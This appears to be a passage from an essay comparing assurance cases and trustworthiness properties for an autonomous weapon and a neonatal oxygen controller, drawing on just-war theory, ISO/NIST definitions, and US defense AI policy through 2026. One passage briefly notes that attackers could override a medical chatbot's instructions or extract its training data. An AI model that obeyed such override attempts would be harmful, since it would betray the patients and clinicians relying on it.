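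In practice many weapons probably receive no review. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, notes that more than 170 states are party to the protocol, but a 2019 estimate found fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The United States is not a party but conducts reviews as a matter of policy. AI makes reviews harder, because reviewers have to understand how developers trained and tested the system, and the developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does. A good assurance case would help by giving the lawyers the technical evidence in an organized form.

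A review can also go out of date. The ICRC wants states to review weapons again after modifying them, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) considers when a system that continues to learn should get a new review. A new review would be reasonable after a software update that enabled the weapon to recognize another kind of truck.

The law may become stricter. In a paper for treaty talks that opened on August 31, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule that the remaining ones may attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank would qualify, but a farm truck that an army has requisitioned would not, because it is military only through its current use. The rules would still allow an attack on a tank even though it is likely to kill the crew.

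### The PRAISE argument pattern

A weapon can be lawful but still morally objectionable, so a legal review does not settle whether it is right to kill the crew. Porter and colleagues try to bring such questions into an assurance case with their principles-based ethics assurance (PRAISE) argument, which has ethical acceptability as its top goal.

The pattern has "4+1" principles, with transparency supporting the four main ones. Those four come from biomedical ethics, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress made them standard with their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Porter and colleagues say they borrowed these principles because they overlap with the values in more than 80 sets of AI principles published between 2014 and 2019, and because doctors without philosophical training have managed to use them. In medicine, respect for autonomy protects patients from doctors who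 would overrule them, but in PRAISE the focus shifts slightly to people's control over their lives as software makes more of the decisions.

Each principle has its own module, or section of the argument:

- Beneficence: the team identifies every group that benefits and shows what it gains, how likely and how important the gain is, and how somebody will check that it lasts.
- Non-maleficence: the team does the same for every group that bears a risk of unjustified harm. Psychological, economic and environmental damage count as well as injury.
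- Human autonomy: the team shows that the system does not manipulate or deceive the people around it, that it responds to the facts they would want it to respond to, that they have given informed consent, and that somebody can stop it in time.
- Justice: the team shows that benefits, risks and limits on autonomy are fairly distributed.
- Transparency: the team shows that people can get the information they need, both about the system's workings and about the decisions its makers took.

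The justice module is the only one that supports the top goal directly. It uses tables of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy from three of the other modules, and the team works through them in three steps:

1. Remove unfair combinations of roles. No group may bear risk without any benefit, groups with minimal benefits must receive compensation, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly limited.
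2. Check that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.
3. Agree on the remaining trade-offs, in a meeting of specialists and the affected groups or their trusted representatives. The participants compare their intuitions about the case with ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

Porter and colleagues assume that a system should not be deployed if its makers cannot get rid of the unfair combinations.

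The overall test is that no affected person could reasonably reject the system's use. This does not require everyone to agree, since people can object to anything. The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines people looking for terms that others with the same aim could not reasonably reject. Porter and colleagues prefer it to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. They doubt that participants in a real meeting could forget who they are, but think an independent ethicist could hold them to a shared aim.

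Some critics consider ethical principles too vague to guide engineers and too weak to bind companies. Porter and colleagues answer that PRAISE defines its terms, has a place for trade-offs, and could gain force as regulators adopt similar requirements. They do not claim that their principles are the only route to an acceptable system, and they acknowledge that teams have no agreed way to measure many of the benefits and harms. Their only worked example is the imaginary robot taxi service. They also leave responsibility to a separate argument, which is a serious omission for a weapon because somebody has to be accountable for the people it kills.

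### PRAISE applied to the weapon

The beneficence module is easy to complete. Friendly troops face fewer enemy vehicles, the commander risks fewer soldiers, and a town in the enemy's path may escape attack. The manufacturer is paid, but the crew of the enemy truck receive no benefit.

People counted as affected appear in the risk table unless the team can argue that they don't belong there. Porter and colleagues leave open whether this group should extend to the miners who dig up the raw materials or to future generations, but they warn that drawing it too narrowly would be willful myopia. A crew that the system is designed to kill is affected far more directly than either. The law also gives the crew protections, such as the right to surrender, and it would be odd for the argument to omit people who are owed those protections.

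The autonomy module is harder to apply to a weapon. Porter and colleagues suggest that trustworthy regulators could consent on behalf of people who cannot do so themselves. The attacker's defense ministry can hardly consent for the targeted crew, and the crew's own government would refuse. People near the system should also be able to stop or avoid it, but the weapon's designers try to prevent this.

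One requirement in this module is still useful. The system should respond to facts that the people at risk would want it to consider, and a crew would want the weapon to detect their surrender. A weapon that compares vehicle shapes with stored pictures will not detect a white flag. The team might never have thought of this if it had left the crew out.

The weapon fails at the first step of the justice module, because the crew bear risk without benefit. Compensation cannot make up for this, as they will probably be dead. Under the working assumption about unfair combinations, the army should not deploy the weapon. The same reasoning would rule out almost any lethal weapon, including one that a country used only to repel an invasion.

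The argument may fail at the same step for the farmer beside the road, depending on what the team compares the weapon with. If the alternative is unguided artillery, a more accurate weapon makes him safer, and he benefits as pedestrians do from a careful robot taxi. But he only bears risk if the alternative is no attack. The pattern does not specify this baseline, so an army could choose the one that favored its weapon.

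### Whether a combatant can reasonably object

The rule about unfair roles may be too strict for war. The underlying test is whether somebody could reasonably reject the decision, and a soldier's objection to being attacked might not be reasonable even though he gains nothing from the attack. Philosophers of war disagree about this, specifically about why a soldier loses the ordinary right not to be killed.

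Michael Walzer gave the traditional answer in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Soldiers on both sides endanger each other, and by fighting they lose their immunity from attack and gain a right to attack the enemy, regardless of which side is in the right. Political leaders are responsible for starting an unjust war, and soldiers only for how they fight it. Walzer sees soldiers on the two sides as moral equals partly because many of them are conscripts or believe what their government has told them.

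On this view, the truck's crew cannot reasonably object to being a target, whichever army they belong to. They could still object to being attacked after surrendering, or to a needlessly cruel weapon. A civilian driving for the army might have a stronger objection if the truck carried food rather than ammunition. Walzer separates people who supply what soldiers need to fight from those who supply what anyone needs to live, but the weapon cannot detect which kind of supplies a truck is carrying.

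Jeff McMahan, the leading revisionist, rejects the equality of soldiers in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people do not lose their rights by defending themselves or others against a wrongful attack. An armed robber, for example, gains no right to shoot a police officer who aims a gun at him. By the same reasoning, soldiers who resist an unjust invasion keep their right not to be killed, while the invaders lose theirs because they bear some responsibility for an unjust threat. Fear or ignorance may reduce that responsibility.

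On McMahan's view, a crew defending its country could reasonably reject the weapon, and an invading crew usually could not. The answer depends on the war, which is awkward for an assurance team because developers may finish the weapon ten years before anyone uses it, and both sides in a war may use the same model. The army could reconsider the claim at the start of each war, but few governments would conclude that their own cause was unjust.

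Walzer has to explain why somebody who picks up a rifle only because invaders have crossed the border should lose a right he had the day before. McMahan has to decide how responsible a person must be before killing him is permissible. A high threshold protects many frightened conscripts in an unjust army and makes even a just defense almost impossible to fight, while a low one may also make targets of some civilians who supported the war. Seth Lazar has pressed this objection, and McMahan replies that civilians seldom bear enough responsibility to justify killing them.

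The two sides are closer on the law. McMahan accepts that the laws of war should treat both armies alike for now, because each would claim to be just and there is no impartial court to decide between them in time. An engineer can therefore rely on the equality of soldiers to claim that the weapon is lawful, but needs more than that to claim that nobody could reasonably reject its use.

Neither view alone justifies the death of the farmer, who has not lost any rights. The team also needs the premise that an attacker may sometimes kill civilians as a side effect. Traditional just-war thinkers accept this if the attacker does not intend the deaths and they are not excessive relative to what the attack achieves. Walzer adds that soldiers must try to reduce the danger to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. The weapon removes the risk to the soldiers who launch it, so its users would have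 to show their care for civilians in some other way, such as by accepting that more tanks will escape.

How the participants reason also matters. Scanlon's approach needs people who want terms that the others could accept, and two armies at war are unlikely to want such terms. Rawls's veil of ignorance may be more practical here, since it can be used without the enemy crew present. A participant could imagine not knowing whether she would be in the truck, in the field or in the town under attack. She might well permit some weapons under those conditions, but she would probably insist that they recognize surrender.

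### PRAISE applied to the infant

The oxygen controller passes the test that the weapon fails. The infant bears most of the risk but also stands to gain the most, through steadier oxygen levels. Nurses, parents and the hospital may benefit too. But the infant cannot consent, understand an explanation or turn the machine off, so other people have to do these things for her.

The suggestion in the pattern that regulators could consent for people who can't is a poor fit for a child. A regulator can decide whether hospitals may buy the controller, but doesn't know this infant or her family. Pediatric practice relies on her parents' agreement. Many ethicists call this agreement "permission" and reserve "consent" for decisions people make about themselves, because parents have less authority over their child's body than adults have over their own.

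Older children add another requirement, assent, which is a child's own agreement, given with as much understanding as her age allows. Under US research rules it has to be affirmative, so not objecting doesn't count. A preterm infant cannot assent, but a 12-year-old with an automated insulin pump can, and she may care more about alarms going off in class than about her average blood sugar. Her refusal is usually binding if the research offers her no direct benefit. If she needs the treatment, her parents and doctors may sometimes go ahead without her agreement, but they should still explain it to her and listen. The assurance case for the pump therefore needs to change as its user grows up.

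Parents are also limited in what they can decide, because they are supposed to act in the child's best interests. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child (1989) makes those interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. Courts sometimes overrule parents on this ground, for example when parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save the child's life. Some ethicists think the standard is too demanding to justify intervening whenever parents fall short of it, since parents have other children and limited money. Douglas Diekema would overrule parents only if their choice put the child at significant risk of serious harm.

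Best interests also affect how the team may use the tables in PRAISE. Suppose the controller is slightly worse for one infant than her nurse would be, but gives the nurse time to help two others. The participants in the justice module might accept that trade. The infant's parents could reasonably refuse it, because their task is to decide for her, not for the ward. But if the real alternative is an overworked nurse who reaches her late, the controller may be better for all three infants, which would remove the conflict. The team would need to know how the ward runs on a busy night to tell which situation applies.

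PRAISE works reasonably well for pediatric care if the team replaces the regulator's consent with parental permission, adds assent for children who can give it, and prevents benefits to other people from outweighing serious harm to the child. Pediatricians are familiar with all three changes, and none of them alters the pattern's basic test.

Other people must speak for both the enemy crew and the infant. The infant's parents normally want what is good for her, and courts can step in if they don't. In the weapon's assurance case, the people who represent the crew work for the army that plans to kill it. An independent ethicist could argue the crew's side, but would have to be free to conclude that the army should not use the weapon.

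### The missing premise

As written, PRAISE fails for weapons because its rule against groups that only bear risk excludes weapons before anyone considers whether an objection would be reasonable. A pacifist might think that result is right, but anyone who thinks some wars of defense are justified would need to change the pattern.

The repair is fairly small. Goal Structuring Notation already has a box for assumptions, and the team could use it to state that it is permissible to attack enemy soldiers until they surrender or can no longer fight. This assumption would exempt those soldiers from the rule about bearing risk without benefit. A second assumption would state when an attacker may cause civilian deaths that he foresees but does not intend. The rest of the pattern could stay, including the requirement to respond to facts that matter to the people at risk.

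Unlike most others in an assurance case, these assumptions can't be tested. An engineer who assumes that the team has identified every credible hazard can look for more and may find one, but no test of the weapon will show whether Walzer or McMahan is right. The assumptions also weaken the conclusion, because the team can claim only that, if soldiers on both sides are legitimate targets, nobody could reasonably reject the weapon's use.

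I think this is enough to save the pattern, provided that the premise is visible.

A team that leaves the assumption unstated still relies on it, because the word "unjustified" in the non-maleficence module will exclude the crew's deaths without explanation. If the assumption has its own box, a reader who agrees with McMahan can point to it and reject the case for an invader's weapon, while accepting the same case for a weapon used by the country under attack.

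## What trustworthiness properties mean in each sector

Trustworthiness sounds like something any good system should have, and its best-known definitions apply to any sector. A team whose top-level claim is "the weapon is trustworthy" may therefore never notice that the claim depends on an assumption about killing soldiers.

ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. According to its notes, the characteristics that apply depend on the context or sector and on the product. Examples include accuracy, privacy, reliability, robustness and transparency.

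The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a trustworthy AI system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST wrote this voluntary framework for all sectors and took several definitions from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. NIST warns that the characteristics can conflict and rarely all apply, and it leaves people to choose metrics and thresholds for their own setting.

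Neither document supports the idea that a property means the same thing in every sector. Under the ISO/IEC definition, trustworthiness depends on whose expectations count. Parents, nurses and hospital managers expect fairly compatible things of an oxygen controller. But a weapon that works cannot meet the expectations of the crew of the enemy truck, so it can be trustworthy only if somebody excluded them as stakeholders before the assessment began.

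These definitions have already reached weapons policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered an update of the US weapons directive and requires national security agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Its definitions of reliability and robustness closely follow the ISO/IEC wording. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue a given set of objectives, whatever those objectives are. The four properties do not include fairness or transparency, although the memorandum separately forbids agencies to embed ideological bias in AI.

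### Reliability

ISO/IEC defines reliability as the ability of an item to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. The two examples already differ in the time interval, since the weapon might sit in a crate for ten years and then fly for 40 minutes, while the controller might run day and night for eight weeks.

Suppose both use a processor that fails on average once in 1,000 hours of operation. If the failure rate is constant, the chance of getting through t hours without a failure is

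R(t) = e^(−t/1000)

The processor's reliability is 99.93% over a 40-minute flight but only 26% over eight weeks, or 1,344 hours. It is excellent for the weapon, at least if it survives storage, but would probably fail during the infant's stay. The White House definition leaves out the time interval, so an office could call the processor reliable without specifying for how long.

The precise properties might read as follows, with invented numbers:

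- Weapon: after up to ten years in storage, at least 99% of weapons complete a 40-minute flight with no fault in navigation, recognition or the ability to break off an attack.
- Controller: over eight weeks of continuous use, no fault interrupts oxygen control for more than ten seconds without sounding an alarm.

A system can have these properties and still fail the people it affects, because it can perform "as required" when the requirements themselves are flawed. A weapon that reliably attacks every vehicle shaped like an army truck will also attack army ambulances built on the same chassis, even though the law of war protects them. On the ward, a controller may reliably sound an alarm whenever SpO2 leaves the target range, but if the infant's pauses in breathing set it off dozens of times in a shift, the nurse may learn to ignore it. No component has failed in either case, and a longer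 reliability test would not reveal the problem.

### Robustness to an enemy and to growth

ISO/IEC defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances. The White House definition also includes circumstances outside the intended operating conditions.

The weapon's circumstances include an enemy who wants it to fail. If A is the set of disguises and decoys that this enemy could afford, the weapon's developers need

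P(error | a) ≤ ε for every a in A

where an error is a missed tank or an attack on a civilian vehicle, and ε is the highest error rate they will tolerate. The infant's circumstances change because she grows. A baby born at 24 weeks may more than triple her weight before she goes home, and her lungs mature, so the same increase in FiO2 may not have the same effect in June as in April. The controller's developers need

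P(SpO2 out of range | w) ≤ δ for every week w of the stay

Both conditions set a limit that must hold for every member of a set, but they require very different evidence. Doctors know roughly how preterm infants grow, so a trial can recruit enough babies at each stage and measure the results. An enemy, however, chooses a disguise after studying the weapon. Suppose one paint pattern in a million makes a tank look like a bus to the weapon. A thousand tests with random patterns have about a 0.1% chance of including that pattern, but an enemy who finds it will paint it on every tank. The weapon's team therefore needs testers who try to fool the weapon, and must repeat the tests as the enemy learns.

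Maintaining performance can also be the wrong aim if a team measures it by how little the system reacts. Puberty makes the body less sensitive to insulin, so the 12-year-old with the automated pump will need larger doses over the next few years. Her pump should ignore faulty readings but adjust to this change. A learned model that treated her rising need as noise might do very well in tests with brief disturbances but gradually undertreat her.

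The corresponding problem for the weapon is surrender. Enemy crews might wave white flags to save their tanks and then go on fighting, so developers could train the weapon to disregard white flags as it disregards camouflage. This would make the weapon more robust to deception, but the weapon would also kill people who had really surrendered.

### Fairness across groups and ages

NIST describes fairness as including concerns for equality and equity, and acknowledges that ideas of it differ between cultures and applications. Engineers often turn it into a requirement for equal error rates:

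P(error | group 1) = P(error | group 2)

The weapon is supposed to treat friendly and enemy vehicles differently. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory body that drafted the US Defense Department's AI principles in 2019, chose "equitable" over "fair" partly because the department aims for an unfair advantage over its adversaries.

Fairness between groups of civilians makes more sense. Pickup trucks look more like military vehicles than small cars do, so farmers may face a greater risk than townspeople. Suppose the weapon would wrongly attack 4 in 1,000 civilian pickups but only 1 in 1,000 cars. The developers could meet a requirement for equal rates by making the weapon worse at recognizing civilian cars, but this would kill more civilians. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) criticize such "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. A better property would first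 cap the rate of wrongful attacks for every group, then limit the gap between groups.

In pediatrics, a device that treats all patients the same can be dangerous. An SpO2 of 97% is normal in a healthy ten-year-old, but in a preterm infant on extra oxygen it is above the target range and may mean the infant is getting too much. The device has to respond differently to the same reading, so the sensible requirement is that it responds correctly about as often at every age.

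Even equal error rates may not be strict enough. If a sensor reads three points too low, a preterm infant and an older child may both receive unnecessary oxygen, but the infant would suffer more harm because her retinal blood vessels are still growing. A pediatric team could reasonably set a tighter limit for the youngest patients, which would make the device deliberately unequal by the general measure.

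A single figure for all patients hides these differences. If a monitor is right for 95% of 9,500 adults and 70% of 500 infants, its overall accuracy is almost 94%. A separate figure for children only partly solves this, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts patients as pediatric until their 22nd birthday when it regulates devices. A study of 20-year-olds would count as pediatric but provide very little evidence about preterm infants.

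Public records often omit even the age range of the people a device was tested on. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorized up to 2023. For about 82% of them, the approval documents did not report the study participants' ages. Some of those studies may have included children, but a pediatrician could not tell from the documents.

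*Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 673 publications that discuss ethical principles for hospital AI. Only 44 developed a specific clinical application, and four of those were in pediatric or maternal care. The review excluded papers that did not mention ethics, so it does not cover all pediatric AI, but it suggests that teams who worry about fairness in general seldom work on devices for children.

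### Transparency and military secrecy

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, knowingly or not. Read literally, that definition counts the crew of the truck among those people.

A weapon's developers would never accept that reading, because an enemy could use a list of the conditions in which the weapon fails to recognize a tank to hide one. But the commander needs the same list, because someone who doesn't know the weapon's limits can't judge whether an attack would be lawful. A workable property would specify who receives which information and withhold all of it from enemies. Before activation, the commander would receive the vehicle types the weapon can recognize, its tested error rates and the conditions that worsen them. After an attack, investigators would receive the log.

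An infant's parents, unlike an enemy, have no reason to exploit the controller's weaknesses. Before they give permission, they should learn what the device does, its known limits, what would happen without it, and who can overrule it. They should also know that choosing the target range means balancing risks to the bowel against risks to the eyes. Doctors need more technical detail, including a record of every change in FiO2.

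Information can be available, as the general definition requires, and still be unusable to the person who has to decide. A company could publish its source code and test data, but few of the parents could find the choice of target range in a software repository. An army could give the commander a complete 400-page file two minutes before the attack, too late to read it.

Secrecy about a weapon's limits also shouldn't extend to everything around it. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office leading the Pentagon's AI work cut its website's leadership page to two people. Spokespeople declined to confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. Publishing the program director's name would hardly help an enemy evade detection, but withholding it makes it harder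 for Congress and the system's users to find out who is accountable.

### Privacy

For NIST, privacy covers the norms and practices that help protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity. It includes freedom from intrusion and some control over information about oneself.

The infant's device collects a continuous medical record. Its privacy property could be that only her parents and the staff treating her can see data that identify her, and that nobody uses those data to develop other products without her parents' permission. Who should have access changes as children get older. The 12-year-old's pump may keep strangers from seeing any of her readings but send every one to her parents' phones, including those that reveal what she ate at a friend's house. Her parents need some of this information to keep her safe, but the general property doesn't specify how much, or when she should start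 to decide for herself.

Strict privacy can also work against children as a group. If hospitals refuse to share infants' records at all, developers may train their models on adults, leaving infants with devices built without data from patients their size.

The weapon photographs roads, homes and people who have no part in the war. The White House memorandum refers to laws that protect the privacy of American citizens, which don't help a farmer in another country. Armies do guard the images, but mainly to stop an enemy from learning how the weapon works, rather than to protect the farmer's privacy. Secrecy and privacy may even favor the same design, in which the weapon transmits nothing and its images are lost on impact. That design keeps strangers from seeing the farmer's house, but if the weapon kills him, investigators will have no images to show why. A better property would require the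 weapon to send the images it used for each attack to a protected archive that only authorized investigators can open.

### From military principles to healthcare

*Adopting and expanding ethical principles for generative artificial intelligence* (Oniani, Hilsman and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest attempt to carry principles from one sector to the other. The researchers, some of them from US Army medical organizations, propose nine principles for generative AI in healthcare. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, so they had chatbots and clinical decision support in mind more than oxygen controllers.

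The GREAT PLEA principles, named for their initials, combine those of the US Defense Department and NATO with others that healthcare needs. The table matches the three lists as the paper does.

| GREAT PLEA | US Defense Department (2020) | NATO (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Governability | Governable | Governability |
| Reliability | Reliable | Reliability |
| Equity | Equitable | Bias mitigation |
| Accountability | Responsible (indirect match) | Responsibility and accountability |
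| Traceability | Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
| Privacy | None | None |
| Lawfulness | None | Lawfulness |
| Empathy | None | None |
| Autonomy | None | None |

Privacy, empathy and autonomy have no military counterpart because they concern how a professional should treat the individual in her care, and weapons are not used to care for anyone. Oniani and colleagues draw support for these three additions from the World Health Organization's principles for health AI, although only autonomy matches directly. Autonomy here means that patients receive care in line with their own values and that clinicians keep control of treatment.

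Several properties also share a name but differ in meaning. The Defense Department's "equitable" principle commits it to deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. GREAT PLEA defines equity as the state in which everyone has a fair and just opportunity to reach their highest level of health. An image recognizer could have very little unintended bias without giving anyone that opportunity. The word "unintended" limits the principle much as "unintentional" limits the military safety standard, since it leaves the army free to single out the enemy on purpose.

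Lawfulness refers to different laws in each sector. Oniani and colleagues replace the law of armed conflict with rules on matters such as liability and patient data. The Defense Department has no separate principle of lawfulness, but it grounded its five principles in the law of war, the US Constitution and the statute that governs the armed forces (Courtney 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*). Evidence that a weapon is lawful would be useless to a hospital, because a lawful attack may kill people.

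Reliability transfers best between the two sectors. Any hospital could adopt the department's version, which calls for well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life. Oniani and colleagues also want generative AI to be at least as safe as human decision-making alone, which gives a medical team a definite standard to test against.

### Whether priorities converge

Oniani and colleagues acknowledge that the two sectors have different purposes and that some offensive uses of AI may conflict with any healthcare principle. They still see "a compelling convergence of priorities" in three areas. Both sectors need AI that works accurately under difficult conditions, have to fit it into real organizations, and should use it to support human decisions and minimize harm.

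The claims about accuracy and implementation are true, but they would be equally true of railway signaling. They show that both sectors do demanding engineering, which is a good reason to share test methods, but they reveal little about either sector's goals. The claim about minimizing harm is weaker, because an army does not try to minimize harm to the enemy.

The method also makes some overlap inevitable. Oniani and colleagues adopt military principles that address concerns shared with healthcare and set aside what they consider specifically military, such as mission effectiveness, operational security and rules of engagement. They then add principles specific to healthcare. This is a sensible way to write a list for hospitals, but it can't show how similar the sectors' priorities were to begin with, because the researchers selected the shared principles for their overlap.

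Adversarial AI, in which somebody deliberately manipulates a system, is one of the concerns they set aside, but it probably belongs in both sectors. They class it as a military matter, yet in discussing privacy they warn that attackers could override a medical chatbot's instructions or extract its training data. Hospitals also face deliberate attacks, mostly from people who only want money.

The case for borrowing the military's principles rests partly on the idea that they have worked. As evidence, Oniani and colleagues cite an article by Kathleen Hicks, who was deputy secretary of defense at the time and so not a neutral judge. Auditors provided better evidence three years later.

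### The Defense Department's principles in late 2026

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, still describes the department's "Responsible AI" approach as the way it implements its ethical principles. The department adopted the five principles in February 2020. In May 2021, it reaffirmed them and set six tenets for putting them into practice, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

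GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, including some that identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's responsible AI tenets. But four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The director of the review told NPR that the tenets came in a memo, not a binding department instruction. The division that helps teach them had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February. The ten projects are a small sample of the department's 378 reported uses of AI, and some were at an early stage, but the results don't support the idea that the military has a proven model hospitals can copy.

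Meanwhile, the department's leaders have given "responsible AI" another meaning. A strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, rejects diversity, equity and inclusion and "social ideology" as influences on AI models. It calls for models that give objectively truthful responses and have no usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Courtney describes the memo as a shift "from principles to timelines". It does not name or rescind the five principles, but it requires the department's AI office to align all existing AI guidance with the memo.

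The equitable principle is in the most doubt. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth presented the strategy in January, he said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to techdatorom's *Hegseth vows to purge woke influences from military AI development* (2026). Hegseth was attacking social justice goals, whereas the 2020 principle concerns unintended bias, which can make a weapon mistake a pickup for a military truck. Because the word "equitable" is general enough to cover both, an official who hears that equitable AI is over might also stop checking for that error, even though nobody objects to that requirement.

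Other general properties now have more force in contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory and that buyers of large language models must obtain enough information to judge whether a model meets the administration's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" principles. These terms present the same difficulty as "fair" or "robust". A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* wondered what objectivity would mean when a system recommends which targets to attack first. A model can report the locations of tanks truthfully, but facts alone can't determine how many civilian deaths would be acceptable to destroy one.

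The five principles were therefore still formally in place in October 2026, but few staff remained to promote them, and leadership had a competing definition of responsibility. Congress may strengthen them. Courtney notes that the defense authorization act for 2026 calls for a department-wide assessment framework that includes principles for the ethical use of AI. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office this autumn, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Vincent reports that its existing programs will continue.

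### Trust and acceptable risk

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the EU oversimplifies trust by treating an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Officials can set a threshold for risk, but people also decide whether to trust a system based on the institution behind it and their own experience of that institution. The public may therefore trust systems that don't deserve it, or distrust ones that do.

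The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so the criticism directly concerns only the medical example. Some parents might trust the controller because they like the nurse, without knowing anything about the controller's risks. Others might distrust the hospital after an earlier mistake but still accept the controller because the nurse can't come often enough. A certificate that the risk is acceptable would be accurate in both cases, but it would not describe either family's trust.

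The distinction matters at least as much for weapons. If a safety board accepts one wrongful attack per 1,000 flights, the soldiers who launch the weapon may have good reason to rely on it. But the farmer it might kill by mistake never accepted that risk, and "trustworthy" would be a strange word for his relationship with the weapon. Yet GAO reports that the department promotes responsible AI partly to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. Greater trust is an improvement only if people previously trusted the system too little. Oniani and colleagues point out that too much trust leads people to use a system where they shouldn't, which can result in friendly-fire deaths or injured patients.

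ISO/IEC has defined "trustworthy" as a technical term, and engineers who know the definition can use it that way. Parents and members of Congress will read the word in its ordinary sense, so an assurance case that they are meant to rely on should state what the risk is, who bears it and who accepted it.

### General lists as prompts

The best argument for general lists is that they remind teams of things their own sector tends to forget. A weapons team that worked only from the military safety standard might never consider what happens to its images of people's homes. A medical team might overlook deliberate attacks, as GREAT PLEA nearly does, and NIST's "secure and resilient" would remind the team to consider them.

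Lists of properties also give different sectors a common language. A company that sells image recognition to both armies and hospitals can explain to each what it means by robustness. An army can then ask about decoys, and a hospital about children's growth. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems* describes a project that aims to develop one method for ethical assurance in digital healthcare, mobile robotics and other fields.

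*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, by Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), is part of the same effort. They recognize that general risk frameworks can leave it unclear how to apply an ethical principle. In their method, a principle such as fairness is a goal at the top of an assurance case, and the team has to specify what it means for their system and support that meaning with evidence. Other teams in the field could then copy or criticize published cases.

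This defense is sound if teams specify these properties, but the evidence from hospitals is discouraging. Ihaddouchen and colleagues measured how many of their 673 publications discussed each of the World Health Organization's six principles in depth. Inclusiveness and equity ranked first at 49%, followed by transparency and explainability at 45%. Only 26% discussed well-being and safety, the principle closest to a hospital's purpose, in depth. Among the 44 papers that developed an application, 48% discussed transparency in depth and 11% discussed well-being and safety, and the researchers rarely found a team that had put a principle into practice.

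The applications may have been safe despite these figures, because medical researchers may report safety as a clinical result without mentioning it as an ethical principle. The list itself included safety. But publications discussed an average of two principles in depth both before and after the World Health Organization issued its guidance in 2021, so a good list seems to have had little effect by itself.

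A team could make a list of trustworthiness properties more useful by writing beside each entry either exactly what it means for this system or why it doesn't apply. For "fairness", the weapon's team would have to state which groups of civilians it had compared and the highest rate of wrongful attacks it would tolerate for any of them. The controller's team would have to give results for each age group, so missing results for infants born before 28 weeks would be obvious.

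## Human control and the option of switching off

Most general lists of trustworthiness properties include human control, and few people in either sector would object to it, but the wording varies. The US Defense Department has a "governable" principle, and the White House memorandum calls for "controllability", the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the American phrase "human judgment" with Britain's "human oversight" and "meaningful human control", and with NATO's "judgment and care".

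These phrases cover at least four powers, and a system can leave people with some of them but not others:

| Power | Weapon | Oxygen controller |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to start the system | The commander | The doctor, with the parents' permission |
| Veto over each action | Nobody | Nobody |
| Power to stop it partway | An operator, if there is a working radio link | Any nurse at the bedside |
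| Responsibility afterward | The commander | The hospital and the manufacturer |

Neither system gives anyone a veto, because approving every FiO2 change would take up the time the controller is supposed to save. A doctor keeps the veto when software only advises. The enemy crew and the infant have none of the four powers.

A person can also have all four and still make a terrible mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, so he gave permission to fire. The shots hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he opposes letting machines make such decisions in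 close ground combat. An army could also hold a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon, but if he couldn't stop it, he would be answering for something he could no longer change.

### The argument for a stop control

Of the four powers, the power to stop is the easiest to specify and test. The argument for it is short:

1. A person can intervene in time.
2. Stopping puts the system in a safe state, a condition that causes no further harm.
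3. Therefore, a stop control makes the system safer.

Switching off works for an industrial press because a press that isn't moving hurts nobody. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in the machine can hit the red button.

The first premise is a claim about time. If T is the time between the start of a fault and irreversible harm, a person can intervene only if

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

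The second premise compares what happens after stopping the system with what would have happened otherwise. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that people will rarely stop the system when it is working properly. This assumption matters a great deal when somebody's life depends on the system continuing, but hardly matters in a factory, where a needless stop interrupts production for a few minutes.

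### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

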